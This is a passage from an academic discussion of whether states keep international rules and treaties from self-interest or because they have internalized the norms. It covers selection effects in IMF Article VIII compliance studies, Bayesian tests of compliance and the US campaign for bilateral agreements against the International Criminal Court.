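Step 4 ignores this possibility. Even if interest would have been enough to make a navy spare the boats, the captains may never have considered it. They may have spared the boats because of their orders, and their admirals may have written the orders because they thought the rule binding. Interest would then have been a backup cause that would have produced the same conduct if the actual cause had failed. So the critics need evidence about how decisions were made, as well as evidence that interest favored the same conduct.

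Asking the people involved in a decision is a more direct way to learn their motives than inferring them from events. Scharf (2009), in *International Law in Crisis*, took up the complaint that Goldsmith and Posner's case studies were largely conjecture, and convened meetings with the ten living former Legal Advisers of the US State Department to discuss how law had influenced policy. But lawyers have an incentive to remember their advice as influential. And a Legal Adviser who did sway a president may have done so by warning of retaliation, in which case the law could affect the decision without anyone accepting it.

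### Where interests come from

Constructivists make a deeper objection. Ruggie argues in his 1998 essay *What Makes the World Hang Together* that the leading theories of international relations take states' identities and interests as given and don't explain how states acquired them. If norms help to form interests, a coincidence of interest may itself be a product of internalization. An admiralty, for example, may see nothing to gain from seizing fishing boats because several generations of officers have learned that a respectable navy doesn't rob fishermen. Even a researcher who carefully measured the admiralty's interests in advance would then attribute the norm's effect to interest.

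The price of a captured boat depends on rules, since buyers pay more when a prize court has given them a title that other countries respect. American naval crews shared in the proceeds of captures until Congress abolished prize money in 1899, so a captain had a personal reason to take the *Lola* in 1898 that he would have lacked two years later. Rationalists can accept all this, because these rules work through the captain's incentives.

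The constructivists' stronger claim is that norms change what people want. Rationalists reply that this claim needs evidence of timing. If fishing boats lost their value before officers came to think it wrong to seize them, the belief probably grew out of self-interest. For the constructivists to be right, the belief has to come first, and what officials want has to change afterward while prices, technology and the balance of power stay roughly the same.

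Historians have had this argument about Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition came when the West Indian sugar economy was already declining, so Britain gave up little. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament ended it. If Drescher has the dates right, declining profits can't explain why Britain came to want abolition.

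The rationalist can still answer that abolitionists had flooded Parliament with petitions, so a member who gave way to them was protecting his own position. This is a fair answer, but it takes as given the petitioners' convictions, which the constructivist set out to explain. The two sides may then agree on every fact about the abolition of the slave trade in 1807 and differ only on whether a government that yields to its citizens' moral beliefs is following a norm or an interest.

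### Why states bother with legal arguments

When governments break a rule, they nearly always claim that they haven't. Critics of rational choice take this as proof that the rules matter. They say that if states cared only about power and advantage, no one would believe their legal and moral arguments, so states wouldn't make them.

Posner and Goldsmith (2000), in *Moral and Legal Rhetoric in International Relations*, answer that purely self-interested states could still have reasons to use moral and legal language. A government may want to deflect suspicion that it is politically unstable or hostile. Talk also helps states coordinate, as when one navy announces which lantern its fishing boats will carry. States use moral and legal terms because people already use them with each other, and the terms work just as well between parties with no morals.

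A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose lenders treat a government that won't profess respect for the fishing-boat rule as a bad risk, and charge it 3 more. A government that professes the rule and later gets caught breaking it loses 6 in reputation. If q is the chance of getting caught, a government that means to break the rule still gains by professing it as long as

3 − 6q > 0,

that is, as long as q is below 0.5. Every government then professes the rule and lenders learn nothing from hearing it, but nobody dares to be the one that stays silent. If q rises above 0.5, governments that mean to cheat stop professing the rule and the talk becomes informative. Even then it tells lenders only that a government expects to keep the rule. It may expect to keep it out of fear.

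Posner and Goldsmith's account defeats the claim that legal talk by itself refutes rational choice. But it has the same limit as step 1, because it shows that self-interest could produce the talk, not that it did. It also works best for talk addressed to other governments. In August 2002 lawyers in the US Justice Department advised in a secret memorandum that an interrogator inflicts torture only if the physical pain is as severe as that of organ failure or death. The officials who relied on it claimed that what they were doing wasn't torture, not that they had a right to torture. They can't have been signaling to other governments, which weren't supposed to see the memorandum. More likely, the interrogators wanted protection from prosecution, because American law, following a treaty, makes torture abroad a crime. So the rule influenced what officials did and how they argued, but we still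 can't say that they accepted it. Goldsmith, who later headed the office that issued the memorandum, withdrew it in 2004.

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, gives a different account of the gap between talk and conduct. He borrows a distinction between a logic of consequences, in which people ask what an action will bring them, and a logic of appropriateness, in which they ask what someone in their position ought to do. In *Sovereignty* (1999), he argues that rulers have acted to stay in power and not out of attachment to international principles. States have professed for centuries that no outsider may interfere in their internal affairs, yet they have interfered in each other's. After the First World War, the victors made new states such as Poland accept treaties protecting their minorities. Krasner uses the term organized hypocrisy for norms that last a very long time even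 though rulers frequently violate them. In *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2011), he writes that the two logics have diverged but sovereignty remains the dominant standard of what is appropriate.

If Krasner is right, we can infer little about how much a norm influences governments from its age or from the respect they profess for it. But hypocrisy benefits a ruler only if some audience cares about the norm or treats respect for it as a sign of reliability. If an audience cares about the norm, then somebody has accepted it, perhaps the voters or the officials of other governments, even if the ruler hasn't. Posner and Goldsmith give the second explanation, which doesn't require anyone to have accepted the norm.

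Kratochwil and Ruggie object to studying conduct alone. Players in a laboratory game can communicate only through their moves, they observe, whereas governments also explain themselves and judge each other's explanations. After the disturbances of May 1968, France restricted imports and asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding". The partners gave both, although, according to Kratochwil and Ruggie, neither the facts nor the trade rules justified the measures. Kratochwil and Ruggie take the episode, which other scholars cite as evidence of cynicism, as evidence that the shared understanding survived the breach. They hold more generally that a violation doesn't refute a norm if the violator excuses or justifies the breach and the others respond in the norm's terms.

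The point is sound but limited. Russia justified the annexation of Crimea by a referendum and the right of self-determination, and in March 2014 the UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. Most of the governments that voted evidently still recognized a norm against taking territory by force, but the vote doesn't show whether Russia had ever accepted that norm. The partners who forgave France may also have expected to need the same leniency one day, which would make their sympathy cooperation in Goldsmith and Posner's sense.

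### The same test for the other side

If violations don't refute a norm, we need to know what would. Scholars who explain conduct by internalization have at least as much room to adjust their explanations after the fact as rationalists do.

| What the navy does | Explanation by interest, after the fact | Explanation by internalization, after the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Spares worthless boats | The boats weren't worth taking | The officers accept the rule |
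| Spares valuable boats | The navy feared retaliation or a bad reputation | The officers accept the rule |
| Seizes boats and offers a legal excuse | The boats were worth it and the excuse was cheap | The excuse shows that the navy recognizes the rule |
| Seizes boats and offers no excuse | The boats were worth it | The navy had not yet accepted the rule, or had stopped accepting it |

Neither side can be proved wrong if each waits to see the conduct before choosing its explanation. Neither theory has then been tested, so we have no reason to prefer either, although rationalists sometimes write as if theirs should be preferred because it is simpler.

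Internalization theorists can expose their theory to refutation in much the same way as the rationalists. They would have to say in advance which governments have accepted a rule, using evidence other than compliance, such as what officers learn in training or write to each other in private. They would also have to say roughly how large a temptation those governments will resist. Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point is a forecast of this kind and could turn out to be wrong. Their last stage, internalization, is harder to test because its main sign is the absence of debate. A historian who had announced in 1897, based on manuals and private letters, that the American navy had internalized the rule against capturing fishing boats would have faced contrary evidence the following April, when the navy seized fishing boats off Cuba.

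## Whether treaties change states or states choose treaties they would keep anyway

Unlike custom, a treaty has a founding date and a list of members, so a researcher can compare a state's conduct before and after it joined, and compare members with states that stayed out. Members of most treaties do well in such comparisons. In the early 1990s several scholars, among them the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued from this record that states usually comply and that punishment has little to do with it. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, weak administration or unforeseen changes, which they thought consultation and technical help could remedy better than sanctions.

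Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, call these scholars the managerial school. They agree with the school that states generally comply with treaties, but think it is wrong about why.

### Easy pieces and shallow treaties

Their example is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than they used to, and fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But she has overlooked the difficulty of the music. Musicians who have hardly rehearsed can avoid embarrassment by choosing Haydn over Mahler or Stravinsky, so she can't judge the value of rehearsals by counting wrong notes alone.

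Governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break, so most existing treaties are ones their members thought they could keep. Because of this selection, a high rate of compliance has two possible explanations. States may be willing to keep any treaty without being threatened, or they may sign only treaties they would keep without threats.

To account for how hard a treaty is to keep, Downs and colleagues propose measuring its depth of cooperation, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that bans seizing fishing boats has no depth if a boat is worth 1 and costs a navy 3 to tow in, because the navy would gain nothing by seizing it. If boats later sell for 10, the same treaty becomes deep.

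Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so researchers have to estimate it, either from conduct at the time of signing or from the trend before it. The choice affects how much the treaty appears to require. Suppose a country emits 100 units of a pollutant, its emissions have been falling by 5 a year, and it signs a treaty that limits it to 80 in four years' time. The treaty requires a cut of 20 from the level at signing, but it requires nothing beyond the existing trend, which would have brought emissions to 80 anyway.

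### How much punishment a deep treaty needs

Downs and colleagues argue that deeper treaties need stronger penalties, and illustrate this with tariffs. Two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods and agree to cut it equally. If either cheats, the other goes back to high tariffs for a number of periods. Both countries have a discount factor of 0.95.

A simplified version shows how this works. The numbers in it are invented, and chosen so that the results come out close to those of Downs and colleagues. Let x be the cut in percent. Suppose that each country gains x − 0.01x² per period from the treaty, compared with having none, and that a country that cheats gains a further 0.32x² before the other side reacts. A punishment costs the cheat the benefit of the treaty for as long as it lasts. If the punishment lasts n periods, it deters cheating as long as

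0.32x² ≤ (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)(x − 0.01x²).

| Cut in tariffs | Benefit of the treaty per period | Gain from cheating once | Periods of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | 9 | 32 | 5 |
| 20% | 16 | 128 | 11 |
| 30% | 21 | 288 | 25 |
| 40% | 24 | 512 | No punishment is long enough |

When two countries double their agreed cut from 5 to 10 percent, the benefit of the treaty slightly less than doubles but the gain from cheating quadruples, so a larger cut needs longer punishment to deter cheating. In the original model, a 5 percent cut needs two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 percent.

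Two countries unwilling to fight long trade wars will agree on small tariff cuts and keep to them. An observer would see perfect compliance and hardly any punishment, and might advise other governments not to bother with penalties. That would be bad advice for governments that want larger cuts, because they would need the threat of penalties to keep to them.

The argument depends on treaties having the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Downs and colleagues admit that it "fizzles" if the managerial school is right that such situations are rare. Agreements like those on which lantern fishing boats should carry need no punishment, however deep the cooperation. Downs and colleagues therefore examine the treaties themselves.

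### What states gave up in arms control, trade and pollution

A government can easily comply with a treaty that allows nearly everything it planned to build. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. Both sides could add missiles on submarines and improve the missiles they had. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of land-based missiles with several warheads to rise by 40 percent by 1985. Each side's total of nuclear weapons, including cruise missiles on bombers, could grow by 50 to 70 percent.

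The Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to cut ozone-damaging chemicals, is a less obvious case because the cuts looked large. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the reductions came before states ratified the protocol, and they cite economists who concluded that it formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make. That may be true of the original protocol, but in 1990 its members agreed to phase out the main chemicals completely, and they also restricted trade in them with countries that stayed outside. The later protocol requires much deeper cuts and penalizes staying out, which is the combination Downs and colleagues would expect.

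Downs and colleagues concede three exceptions, all from the end of the Cold War. One treaty eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, another reduced conventional forces in Europe, and the START treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent. None had much enforcement. But they argue that the treaties may be shallower than they look, because the forces removed were built up by a political system that no longer exists. Judging the treaties against that system's conduct would be like measuring NATO's effect by comparing Germany's behavior after 1945 with its behavior during the war.

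One weakness of this reply is that Reagan and Gorbachev signed the missile treaty in December 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Soviet policy had already changed under Gorbachev, but if that makes the treaty shallow, we could call any deep treaty shallow by supposing that its members changed their minds shortly before signing. An estimate of what a state would have done without a treaty needs evidence from before the treaty, just as an estimate of its payoffs does.

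States have also broken deep treaties on purpose. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and had no effective penalties. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Neither ambiguity nor a lack of administrative capacity can explain this.

The managerial school's favorite case also involves a penalty. From 1954 international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and for over twenty years discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks. The tanks were expensive and left less room for cargo, yet almost every owner who had to install them did so. Ports could detain a tanker without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. The new rule clearly changed what owners did, even if they cared no more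 about clean seas than before.

Trade law shows the same pattern over time. Under the old trading system, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. When members agreed on much larger reductions in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation nearly automatic. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) reports a correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect) between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. The managerial school doesn't predict this link. The correlation doesn't prove that enforcement makes depth possible, since governments that take a problem seriously may choose both deep commitments and strong enforcement.

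Downs and colleagues concede that technology, relative prices, domestic political change and ideas have produced more cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They leave ideas aside because policymakers don't know how to use them to change what governments want. That is reasonable for scholars who want to give practical advice, but it leaves open whether states sign some treaties because they have already internalized the norms in them.

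### Article VIII and the countries that signed it

Measuring depth case by case requires judgment, so political scientists have looked for a treaty with enough members and years of data to test statistically. The best-known dispute concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A member that accepts this article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports, so a shopkeeper who buys refrigerators from Japan, for example, must be able to get yen to pay for them. Governments that run short of foreign currency are tempted to ration it.

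Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement makes a good test because outside pressure is weak. The IMF doesn't directly reward states for signing or punish them for declining. A signatory can't formally withdraw. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than non-signatories, after controlling for economic conditions and other things she could measure. She attributed the difference to reputation, because breaking a legal promise on money worries investors and traders.

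Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalyzed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. In the raw data, governments restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly records for countries that had signed (350 of 1,354) and 76 percent of those for countries that hadn't (1,326 of 1,746).

Von Stein likens comparing states that sign a treaty with states that don't to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it. The sick will take it and the healthy will avoid the side effects, so comparing the two groups confuses the effect of the drug with that of the disease. A proper trial assigns the drug at random. Nobody can assign treaties this way, and the IMF's procedure was far from random. It first encouraged members to remove their restrictions, and usually urged them to sign only after they had done so.

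The timing fits this procedure. In about the four years before signing, the share of countries restricting payments fell from 70 percent to 31 percent. Once other conditions are taken into account, they behaved no differently in those years from countries that had already signed. Restrictions were rarest in the year of signing and became somewhat more common afterward. Even decades before they joined, countries that would eventually sign restricted payments less than countries that never did.

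Simmons accounted for conditions she could measure, such as growth and reserves. But some causes are hard to measure, like how strongly a government believes in open markets. Von Stein deals with these by adapting a method that the economist James Heckman devised in the 1970s. It uses one equation to predict which states sign and others to predict which restrict payments, then checks whether errors in predicting signing are correlated with errors in predicting restrictions.

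Suppose a country's income, trade and reserves give it a 20 percent chance of signing a treaty, and it signs anyway. Something unmeasured probably influenced its decision. If such countries also restrict payments less often than their measured conditions predict, the same unmeasured factor probably explains both. The researcher can estimate the strength of this pattern and subtract its contribution from the treaty's apparent effect. Among signatories, von Stein found a correlation of −0.53 between the unmeasured influences on signing and those on restricting payments, which means that unmeasured factors that made countries more likely to sign also made them less likely to restrict.

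After this correction, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and had almost no effect in later years. Von Stein estimates that selection accounts for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect found by ordinary methods. She concludes that Article VIII mainly screens governments, because only those already willing to keep payments open will accept the burdens of signing. The signature can therefore be informative to markets even if it doesn't bind anyone.

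The fall from 70 to 31 percent may also have happened because governments that planned to sign started complying early, to have a good reputation by then. Von Stein gives reasons to doubt this. If the legal promise mattered, the IMF would have pressed members to make it earlier. A government that cared about its reputation after signing wouldn't slip back so soon. And concern about reputation can't easily explain why future signatories behaved differently decades before they signed.

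Von Stein's reasons are good, but they don't remove the problem completely. People learn to drive before they get a license, partly because a license is required. If some governments lifted their restrictions in order to qualify for Article VIII status, then the treaty changed their conduct before they signed, and a method that treats all earlier changes as selection will miss that effect. She ends by asking when the prospect of membership is enough to make a state comply.

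### Changing one assumption at a time

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied in the same issue of the journal. They argue that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening doesn't count against constraint. A government that signs expects to be able to comply, so signatories are a select group. Later, a recession or a fall in export prices may tempt it to break the treaty in ways it hadn't foreseen, and its promise may then hold it back.

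They also found a fault in von Stein's equation for predicting who signs. It included an indicator for every year after a country had signed. The indicator can equal one only for countries that have signed, so the equation was partly using the outcome to predict itself. In 1,232 cases it predicted signature with a probability above 0.999999. Estimates made under these conditions are inconsistent, meaning they would not settle on the right value even with unlimited data.

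Setting that aside, Simmons and Hopkins asked how much of the gap between 27 and 13 points really came from selection. Von Stein had changed several things at once. Simmons and Hopkins kept her model but switched off the correction for unmeasured factors, and then compared the results with the correction on and off. In the first year since a country's last restriction, the correction lowers the estimated effect from 0.137 to 0.098, and in the second year from 0.164 to 0.129. (Their second year corresponds to von Stein's first full year without restrictions, which is why her 13 points and their 0.129 agree.)

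Selection in this sense therefore lowers the treaty's estimated effect by only about 4 points. Most of the remaining difference came from how each study adjusted for the time since a country last imposed restrictions. Simmons used a smooth curve, while von Stein used separate adjustments for particular years. Simmons and Hopkins calculate that the original study would have reported an effect of 12.4 points in the second year since the last restriction if it had used von Stein's adjustments.

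This supports the claim that the treaty has an effect more than it supports the size of the original estimate. Simmons's estimate falls by half because of a technical choice unrelated to international law, and neither option is obviously wrong. The recalculated estimate is fairly precise, with plausible values from 8 to 17 points. Von Stein's model gives almost the same figure for that year, 12.9 points, but its range is much wider, from a reduction of 28.5 points to an increase of 3.5.

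### Pairing members with non-members

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs a country that signed with one that was as similar as possible but didn't sign, and compares what the two did next. For example, if a country with modest reserves restricted payments in three of the four years before it signed, its match should have similar reserves and restrictions in three of those same years. If the signatory then restricts less than its match, the treaty is a plausible reason.

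Simmons and Hopkins divided the data into six-year periods and looked for matches for 66 countries that signed in the fifth year of a period. They had 1,634 periods without a signature to choose from, but most were too different to use. A typical signatory had an estimated 43 percent chance of signing, compared with 2 percent for a typical non-signatory. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. They also matched countries on signs of political will, such as whether a country belonged to the trading system and whether it had opened itself to foreign capital.

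Signing reduced the probability of payment restrictions by 17.7 points in the year of signature and by 24.2 points in the following year. The intervals around these estimates are wide, from an increase of about 1 point to a decrease of 36 in the first year and from a decrease of 4 to one of 43 in the second. The matched signatories were also unusual, since in one set of matches 66 percent were still restricting payments the year before they signed, whereas von Stein found that only 31 percent of all signatories were. The IMF generally didn't let a country sign while it kept restrictions, so some of the sudden improvement may reflect this entry condition rather than the effect of having signed.

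Matching also adjusts only for what the researcher has measured. In a study of telephone calls urging Americans to vote, Alan Gerber and Donald Green used matching to compare people on the call list whom nobody had called with similar people who weren't on the list. Neither group had received a call, so the true effect was zero, but the comparison produced a 5.6-point difference in turnout, which must have come from unmeasured differences between the groups.

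Yonatan Lupu's 2013 article *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* tries to estimate states' preferences from which treaties they join. It uses the spatial model, which political scientists often use to place legislators on a line from left to right according to their votes. A researcher studying a human rights treaty can then match a member with a non-member whose other commitments suggest similar preferences. This goes further than controlling for income or democracy, but it measures governments' willingness to sign, and some that sign readily may not intend to comply.

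In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) re-examined Article VIII with a method designed for hidden causes. Like von Stein, they used linked equations and looked for patterns in the errors. Von Stein assumed that the errors follow a two-dimensional bell curve, and such models can go badly wrong if they don't. Braumoeller and colleagues tried 17 forms for the relationship between the errors and kept the one that fitted best.

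They first tested the flexible method on artificial data with a known effect and a planted hidden cause. Matching missed the true effect by 41 to 145 percent on average, and the flexible method missed it by 7 percent or less. These tests favor the flexible method because every one included a hidden cause, but hidden causes very probably affect the Article VIII data too.

Braumoeller and colleagues found that signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 5.9 percentage points among signatories. They estimated that it would have reduced the probability by 10.5 points among non-signatories, and they take the difference as evidence of screening, because the countries that stayed out would have had to change more. The effect on signatories stayed between 5 and 10 points for about ten years. In Simmons's original estimates, the effect faded within five years, so the treaty's influence now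 looks weaker but longer-lasting.

| Study | How it deals with selection | Estimated fall in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons, 2000 | Controls for measured conditions | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein | Heckman-type model with hidden causes | 13 points at first, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching on measured conditions | 17.7 points in the year of signing, 24.2 in the next |
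| Braumoeller and colleagues | Flexible model with hidden causes | 5.9 points for signatories, lasting about ten years |

The estimates aren't exactly comparable, because some are averages and others apply to particular years. Still, every method finds at least a temporary effect, and the two that allow for hidden causes find much smaller ones. Article VIII therefore seems to have changed what states do, but most of the difference between members and non-members seems to have existed beforehand, since even 27 points is only about half of the raw gap.

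### A treaty's effect is not proof of acceptance

Even if all four studies had agreed on 27 points, that would not show that any government had internalized the rule on payments. Imagine two finance ministers whose countries have signed Article VIII and are running out of dollars. One would like to ration dollars but expects lenders to raise their rates if she breaks a legal promise. The other thinks a government has no right to tell people whom they may pay. Neither imposes restrictions, so the researcher records a zero for both.

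Simmons's 2000 article explains compliance by reputation, and she and Hopkins write that signatories try harder to avoid restrictions because they have staked their reputations on doing so. Simmons, who found the largest treaty effect, is therefore a rationalist on this point. Her evidence counts against the view that treaties don't matter, but Keohane would have predicted the same result, because he thinks states keep agreements for fear of losing more later.

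Evidence of screening is just as ambiguous. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, notes that theories in which states reveal their type by accepting the burdens of ratification can predict who will comply, but can't explain why some states are more committed to begin with. They may be committed because compliance requires little of them, or because they think the rule is right. Von Stein imagines a country whose leaders adopt the IMF's economic beliefs, lift their restrictions, and sign about four years later. These leaders accepted the norm before signing, but a model that corrects for selection treats their change of mind as an unmeasured cause and excludes it from the treaty's estimated effect. A study can therefore find that a treaty has no effect even when the state complies because its leaders internalized the norm.

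Comparing members with non-members can also miss internalization. Simmons notes that states that never ratify a treaty may still internalize and practice its norms, so studies that treat ratification as the cause may underestimate the wider effect. Suppose that 60 percent of governments would restrict payments without a norm against it, and that the norm lowers this to 30 percent among members and 40 percent among non-members. Comparing the two groups shows a difference of only 10 points, although the norm has lowered restrictions by 30 points among members. If non-members accepted the norm as fully as members did, the difference would be zero and the treaty would appear to have no effect.

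Something like this happened with the rule that a neutral flag protects enemy goods. The United States declined to sign the Declaration of Paris in 1856, but in April 1898, at the start of the war with Spain, it announced that it would follow the declaration's rules. In a comparison of members and non-members, American restraint would count as evidence that the declaration made no difference. But the United States also wanted to stay on good terms with Britain and other neutral traders, so its restraint doesn't prove that it accepted the rule.

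Braumoeller and colleagues let the link between the unobserved causes of signing and the unobserved causes of restricting vary with the number of years since a country signed, partly to detect gradual internalization of the treaty's norms or disenchantment with them. If governments were growing attached to the rule, the unexplained part of their conduct should have moved toward compliance over time. Instead, it moved weakly away from compliance. Braumoeller and colleagues suggest this may reflect a loss of enthusiasm after changes of government. The evidence is thin, because many things besides attachment can change in a decade and the estimate of the link is imprecise, but it does not support Koh's expectation that obedience becomes part of how a government runs.

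Better statistical analysis of the same records can do little more to show whether treaties change states or states choose treaties they would keep anyway. Observers can learn more from cases where states gain a new incentive to break a commitment, as when the United States pressed members of the International Criminal Court to agree never to surrender Americans to the court.

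## What states do when keeping a commitment becomes costly

A navy that accepts the rule and one that is merely indifferent to the boats will show the same restraint as long as the boats stay worthless, so another decade of logbooks won't distinguish them. An observer needs a situation in which the two would probably act differently. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, lets the observer calculate how informative a situation is.

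### What one act of compliance is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. For a government that has just complied with a norm, the formula is

odds of internalization afterward = odds beforehand × P(it complies, if it has internalized the norm) ÷ P(it complies, if it hasn't).

The table applies the formula to fishing boats, assuming the observer starts with even odds, a probability of 50 percent. The probabilities in the second and third columns are invented.

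| | Chance of sparing boats if the norm is internalized | Chance of sparing them if it isn't | Observer's belief after the navy spares them | Observer's belief after the navy seizes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worthless boats** | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| **Valuable boats** | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% | 31% |

The odds that the navy accepts the rule grow by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, when it spares worthless boats, and by a factor of 6 when it spares valuable ones. Navies that accept the rule spare valuable boats less reliably than worthless ones, because people who accept a rule still sometimes give in to temptation. Sparing valuable boats is still better evidence of acceptance, since a navy that doesn't accept the rule would seldom do it. Because navies that accept the rule sometimes break it, a single seizure of valuable boats makes the observer less confident that the navy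 accepts the rule but doesn't rule it out.

A long record of compliance adds little if the evidence is weak for the same reason every year. If each year were an independent test, 34 years of sparing worthless boats would persuade an observer about as much as one year of sparing valuable ones. But a boat that wasn't worth towing last year usually isn't worth towing this year either, so the later years add very little to the first. Morgenthau could therefore concede that states had complied with international law for four centuries without changing his view of it.

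The 0.10 is the least secure number in the table because it covers every navy that doesn't accept the rule, including those with other reasons to hold back. If neutral merchants are watching, and half of these navies would spare valuable boats because of them, the odds that a navy accepts the rule are multiplied by only 0.60/0.50, or 1.2, and the observer's belief rises only to 55 percent. So before treating compliance as costly, an observer has to subtract all the other incentives to comply.

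### Four tests and how each can mislead

We can add these incentives to the earlier inequality, V − C > w, in which V is what a boat fetches, C the cost of towing it and w the weight the navy gives to the rule for its own sake. Let d be the chance that outsiders find out about a seizure and L what the navy loses if they do. The navy then seizes the boat if

V − C − dL > w.

Nobody can observe w, but an observer can look for times when the other terms change. The simplest test is whether a state keeps complying after the rule turns against its interest, which here means after V rises above C. Continued restraint is evidence of acceptance only if dL is small, and reputation often makes dL large. Restraint may also reflect inertia, because standing orders can outlast the circumstances behind them by several years. The cost must also matter to whoever makes the decision, and a president who distrusts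 his army may not mind losing military aid.

Another test is whether compliance continues when detection is unlikely. When d is near zero, penalties and the loss of reputation no longer deter a breach. Suppose a boat fetches 4 and costs 3 to tow, and the navy would suffer a loss of reputation worth 2 if the seizure were discovered. A captain who cares only about advantage takes the boat whenever he thinks the chance of discovery is below one half. The test is useless for worthless boats, which he would leave alone even if he were certain not to be caught. It is also hard to carry out, because the observer has to learn what officials did when they believed no one would find out. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran a large germ-weapons program. It denied this until Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in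 1992. Anyone who counted the Soviet Union as compliant before then mistook concealment for compliance, and hidden breaches inflate the apparent compliance record of every rule that nobody monitors.

An observer can also estimate how much weight a state gives a rule by watching how compliance changes as the gain from breaking it rises. If a navy begins to take boats when their value V reaches 9, with C at 3 and dL at 2, then the weight w is 4. But any error in the penalty dL produces an equal error in w. If dL is really 6, w is zero and the navy complied only out of fear. Compliance over a small range of values therefore proves little, and no government is likely to comply at every value. It would be more convincing if the navy still left the boats alone when V rose and also when dL fell.

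Finally, an observer can compare the reasons officials give in public with those they give in private. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers objected to a surprise air strike because it would resemble Pearl Harbor. Most of them didn't know that Kennedy was recording the meetings, so they weren't performing for the public. But they also feared Soviet retaliation against Berlin, and we can't tell from the recordings which worry would have been enough by itself. Private papers have an audience too, since officials write memoranda to impress superiors or protect themselves, and those who keep quiet may do so to avoid leaving a record.

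A fully internalized norm may leave no private record, because nobody proposes breaking it. If an archive never mentions seizing fishing boats, the omission is informative only if the archive also records someone asking for options when seizing them would have helped. Suppose a blockading fleet is short of food, its admiral asks for every possible remedy, and his staff lists eleven without mentioning the fishing boats in plain view. This suggests that the staff had internalized the norm so fully that they never considered seizing the boats, although they may just have overlooked the option.

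### An American request to every country

The American campaign against the International Criminal Court is a good case for these tests because a powerful state suddenly began penalizing other states for keeping a recent promise. The Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, gives it jurisdiction over these crimes if they were committed since 1 July 2002 on a member's territory or by a member's citizen. An American accused of a war crime in Kenya, which is a member, could therefore face trial before the Court even though the United States is not. The Court is supposed to step in only when national courts are unwilling or unable to act, but its own judges decide when that condition is met.

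The Bush administration first sought protection from the Court at the United Nations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court (ICC)*, it threatened to veto the renewal of the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia. The Security Council then deferred for a year any prosecution of peacekeepers from states outside the Court, and it extended the deferral only until July 2004. Meanwhile the administration asked governments everywhere to sign bilateral agreements not to surrender Americans to the Court. Congress provided that members of the Court that had not signed by 1 July 2003 would lose American military aid, unless they belonged to NATO or a list of other favored allies, or the president waived the cut in the national interest.

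Cotton wrote in the *African Human Rights Law Journal* that 100 governments had reportedly signed by May 2007, while 54 had publicly refused. In sub-Saharan Africa, 37 of 47 had signed. Kenya, Lesotho, Mali, Namibia, Niger, South Africa and Tanzania were still refusing.

Nooruddin and Payton (2010), in *Dynamics of influence in international politics*, point out that this episode avoids a common problem in research on sanctions. Normally a government chooses whom to threaten, and scholars see only those cases. Here the United States asked every state, so researchers can compare those that gave in with those that didn't without worrying that Washington's choice of targets biased the comparison. Selection into membership remains a problem, because states chose whether to join.

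The statistics treat a member's signature as a departure from its commitment, but lawyers disagree about whether it was one. Article 98 of the Rome Statute bars the Court from demanding a surrender that would make a state break certain other international agreements. The United States said its agreements fell under this article, and European governments mostly answered that it covered a narrower class of agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Criminal Court (ICC)* describes a vigorous debate over when such an agreement takes precedence over a request from the Court. A government could therefore sign while sincerely believing that it was keeping its commitment. Signing also didn't immediately require it to hand over or withhold anyone.

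### Kelley's evidence and the price of refusing

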